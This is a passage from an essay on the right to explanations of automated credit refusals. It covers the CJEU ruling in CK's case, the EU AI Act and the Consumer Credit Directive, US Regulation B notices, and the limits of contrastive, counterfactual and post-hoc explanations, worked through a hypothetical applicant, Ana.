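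A Vienna court then appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive at least:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account.

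There was good reason to check the company's explanation, because the information CK received showed that she had very good credit, whereas the assessment behind the refusal implied that she couldn't be trusted to pay €10 a month. If the Vienna court was right about this, the explanation was plainly unfaithful, because it described a different result from the one used to refuse her the contract.

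### What counts as meaningful information

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation. Scholars had argued about this for years, because the regulation mentions an "explanation" only in its recitals, which are not binding. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles argued in 2017 that the GDPR's binding rights, taken together, required explanation in practice. The CJEU similarly reasoned that people can't effectively use their GDPR right to contest automated decisions unless they understand the reasons for them.

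The company must therefore describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company also can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The lender's rule for Ana fits on one line, so putting it into words might satisfy the court. That is a practical advantage of the readable models that Rudin recommends.

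The words "actually applied" seem to require a faithful explanation. The CJEU didn't discuss explanation software, but a lender probably couldn't meet this standard with an explanation that fits the opposite decision equally well, as Clive's did.

The court also held that the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient to tell CK to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a contrastive explanation with a witness. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) overstates this part of the ruling by presenting it as something companies must explain, whereas the judgment only allows a national court to accept such an explanation. A Swiss commentary, CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, more cautiously calls this approach a good method.

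The lender could write to Ana that it would have approved her with a high income and no debt. But this wouldn't tell her that it had also used information about her job. The lender could fix this by adding that a high income and a steady job would also have been enough, since the two contrastive explanations together include every feature relevant to her refusal.

### Trade secrets

A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

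In this procedure, a court-appointed expert could use a logic-based solver to confirm that a low income guarantees refusal, and Ana could learn the result without seeing the model. Someone would still need to check that the lender had given the court the same model it used to refuse her.

Few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as CK did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after her 2019 victory, and the Vienna court still had to apply that ruling to her case.

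### What European lenders owe in late 2026

The right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender may not be able to avoid it by having an employee sign each refusal, because an earlier CJEU ruling, from 2023, on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA treats the score itself as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*).

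Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people the right to ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, but the act must list the system's use as high-risk, and the decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

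It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. An online guide to the AI Act lists 2 August 2026 as the starting date for *Article 86*. Days before that date, an amendment to the act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force. For listed uses such as hiring and credit, it postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't mention Article 86, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that duties the amendment doesn't specifically address keep their original dates. So the right appears to have started 16 months before the rules that identify the systems it covers.

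Even after December 2027, the right may not cover every system. The act will generally apply to high-risk systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, so a private employer that keeps an old hiring model might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't help loan applicants, because it applies only where other EU laws don't already provide the same right. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 provides it for loans. When a credit assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic of the processing and its effect on the decision. The directive works through national laws, which its original text required member states to apply from 20 November 2026.

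It doesn't define "logic", and Górski points out that the word could cover anything from a note that the lender used AI to a set of equations. Because the GDPR's wording is so similar, the ruling in CK's case is the obvious guide to what the word means. The GDPR may change, though. On 1 July 2026 the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the EU's legislative process.

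### American refusal notices

The American requirement that lenders give reasons for refusing credit is much older. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a refused applicant receives a notice with the "principal reasons", in practice no more than four. The reasons listed on a sample form include "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". The lender must give its actual reasons and may not omit a principal one. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

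The official guidance describes two ways to choose the reasons when a lender scores applicants by points. Both look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below an average. One uses the average of people who only just passed, and the other uses the average of all applicants. Suppose another lender gives up to 40 points for income and up to 30 each for job and debt, and requires 60 to pass:

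| | Income | Job | Debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Average of people who just passed | 25 | 25 | 12 | 62 |
| Average of all applicants | 32 | 18 | 15 | 65 |

Ana falls shortest on her job (by 20 points) when compared with people who just passed, and on income (by 17) when compared with all applicants. Full marks on either factor alone would not have changed the decision, because her total would rise only to 55. As Barocas and colleagues point out, these methods measure distance from an average, not from the approval cutoff. A lender could list every factor if there were only three, but has to choose which ones to list when there are hundreds.

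Recent changes have removed some of the guidance on this duty but left the duty in place. In May 2025 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew two circulars about refusal notices, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list. One dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms and the other with the proper use of the sample forms. The bureau then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notices.

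### Two true reasons, two complaints

Ana's original lender can truthfully give either of two sufficient reasons for refusing her. If it cites her low income, she will probably look for mistakes in its record of her earnings, or argue that its income requirement is too high. If it cites her debt and lack of a steady job, she might show that she has paid off the debt, or argue that a contract her client renews every year is steady work.

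She could win either argument and still not get the loan. If the lender cites her income, and she proves that it recorded the wrong figure and her income is high, it must still refuse her under its rule because she has debt and no steady job. If the lender instead cites her job and debt, and she persuades it that her job is steady, it must still refuse her because of her income. In both cases, the lender refuses her the second time for a reason it didn't mention the first time.

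To overturn the refusal by correcting the facts, Ana has to show that the lender was wrong about her income and about either her job or her debt. These two combinations are her contrastive explanations, so they are more useful for planning a complaint than a single sufficient reason, which supports the CJEU's suggestion. She needs both, because if the lender mentions only income and job, she might not think to send the receipt that proves she has paid off her debt.

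A lender that cited only {income} would probably break the rules in both places. In Europe, Ana wouldn't learn that the lender had also used her job and debt. In the United States, she could argue that the lender had omitted a principal reason, because her debt and lack of a steady job were enough to refuse her. Listing all three factors would avoid both problems, but she might then think she has to change all three.

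### Advice that stops working

Barocas and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use an explanation to do better next time. Their central objection is that people usually can't change one feature without changing others. Ben, for example, has debt, a steady job and a low income. His contrastive explanation is {income}, since with a higher income he would get the loan. A raise from his present employer would get him the loan, but if he moves to a better-paid job, the lender may no longer count his employment as steady and would then refuse him for having debt and no steady job.

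Logic-based explanations offer a good remedy for this. A solver can compute a sufficient reason for the approval Ben wants, as well as for the refusal. The reason for approval is {high income, steady job}, so the lender could tell him that it will approve him if he earns more and keeps a steady job, whatever happens to his debt or age. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who assumes the bank's advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model it may not, but a sufficient reason that leaves out age would guarantee that it does.

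That guarantee lasts only until the lender retrains its model, which lenders do regularly, so Ben could follow the advice and then be judged by a different rule. Sandra Wachter and her colleagues, who proposed counterfactual explanations as a way to comply with the GDPR, therefore argue that the law should treat these explanations as promises. The lender would have to approve anyone who made the recommended changes, even if its model had since changed. This would protect Ben, though a lender would probably want a time limit, since a recession could make lending under the old rule much riskier.

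Deciding which changes are small raises other problems. To compare income with years in a job, a program needs a common scale, which it usually takes from the lender's data. One lender's scale might treat another year in the job as equal to $5,000 of extra income, while a competitor's might treat it as equal to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different advice, and neither scale reflects how hard each change would be for her. A lender could give better advice if it learned more about her health, family and plans, but she might reasonably prefer to keep those private.

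Borrowers also care about the terms of a loan, as well as approval. A lender might tell Ana how to qualify for an expensive loan when other changes would have qualified her for a cheap one. She might not know the cheaper loan existed, and the lender would have a financial reason not to mention it.

The most serious objection is that advice about what to change can hide discrimination. Programs that generate counterfactuals often favor features that people can change easily. If a model refused someone partly because of her race, she might receive advice to reduce her debt. The advice might work, but she would believe the refusal had been within her control and never learn that she had grounds to sue. Principal reasons are better suited to exposing discrimination, because they are supposed to show what counted against her, whether or not she can change it.

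### Explanations chosen by an interested party

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, see a more fundamental problem than bad advice. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model want the most informative explanation, but a lender explaining a refusal knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has a reason to choose one she can't easily challenge.

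Heuristic explainers give a lender many explanations to choose from. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction about the same person, using data with 12 features, and the methods disagreed about which features mattered. For example, SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. A lender can also adjust a method's settings, change the comparison group, or train the model differently. An outsider could not easily show that the lender made these choices in bad faith, because there is usually no single correct explanation to compare with.

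Requiring proof removes part of this freedom, because a lender that must give a sufficient reason can't cite features that don't guarantee the refusal. But it can still choose among true reasons, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* notes that there may be many, especially when features can take many values. When there are too many to list, the obvious safeguard is to take the choice away from the lender by having a regulator or the applicant set the order in which the program deletes features.

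Neither safeguard deals with a lender's power to decide what counts as a feature. The phone operator in CK's case could have given her score from Dun & Bradstreet as a true sufficient reason for refusing her. If the operator refused everyone with that score, a solver could quickly prove that the score was sufficient, and CK would have learned nothing. The SCHUFA ruling helps here because it requires the scoring company to explain the score itself. A lender could also give an uninformative reason of this kind using its own model, by combining debt, address and age into a "stability rating" and then citing the rating.

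Bordt and colleagues conclude that regulators should often test a model's decisions directly instead of relying on its explanations. They argue that anyone unwilling to leave the lender this much discretion should forbid black boxes and require interpretable or otherwise constrained models. Direct testing is better for finding a pattern of discrimination, since an auditor can change applicants' recorded sex and see whether the decisions change. But it doesn't help Ana respond to her own refusal, so it can't replace the right that CK went to court for.

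### Why low income should count

Even with a complete and honest explanation, Ana would know only which facts led to her refusal. A proof that her low income was enough to refuse her takes the lender's rule as given, so it can't show that the rule is lawful or fair. Under the official European guidelines on automated decisions that Górski quotes, companies should explain why they consider the data they use "pertinent", and a solver can't work that out from the model.

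Górski compares a bank making a lending decision to a judge. A judge has to connect the facts to the law, but she isn't expected to describe which neurons fired as she reached her verdict. If she relies on an expert witness, she can't just write that the expert decided. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard, and that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification as well as a technical account.

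He is right to ask for both, because a justification can be sound without being faithful. Ana would then spend her time answering an argument that played no part in the decision. A faithful explanation identifies the reason the lender has to defend.

To defend low income as a ground, the lender would need evidence that it has the right figure, which European applicants can check through their right to see their own data. It would also need repayment records showing that people with low incomes default more often on loans like the one Ana wants, since a threshold that makes sense for a mortgage may be absurd for a contract that costs €10 a month. The Consumer Credit Directive reflects this by requiring lenders to assess people on financial information that is relevant, accurate and proportionate to the size and risks of the loan.

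Whether a rule discriminates can also depend on how it affects different groups. Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply, and the rule refuses 500 of the women and 300 of the men because their incomes are low. A solver can prove that sex never affects a decision, because the rule doesn't use it, but this proof doesn't show whether the gap between women and men is acceptable. To judge that, a court would want to know how well income predicts repayment, and whether another measure, such as the monthly payment as a share of income, would predict it as well with a smaller gap.

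Whether a court will ask depends on where the applicant lives. According to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critique by a consumer-law group, Regulation B had included an "effects test" for such cases since 1977. The July 2026 amendment removed it. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) warns lenders that applicants may still try to bring these claims under the statute itself, and Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* notes that many state laws still allow them. A refusal could therefore be lawful in one state and unlawful in another, even if the model, the applicant's data and the proved reason were identical.

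Ana's best argument may be about why lenders ask about steady jobs, rather than about statistics. They want to know whether an applicant's earnings will continue. Her client has renewed her contract every year, so she can argue that her earnings will continue even if her work doesn't fit the lender's definition of a steady job. The GDPR gives people in her position the right to put such an argument to a human being. If the reviewer accepts it, Ana will still need to deal with her income, but the lender will have learned that its definition excludes people it wasn't meant to exclude.
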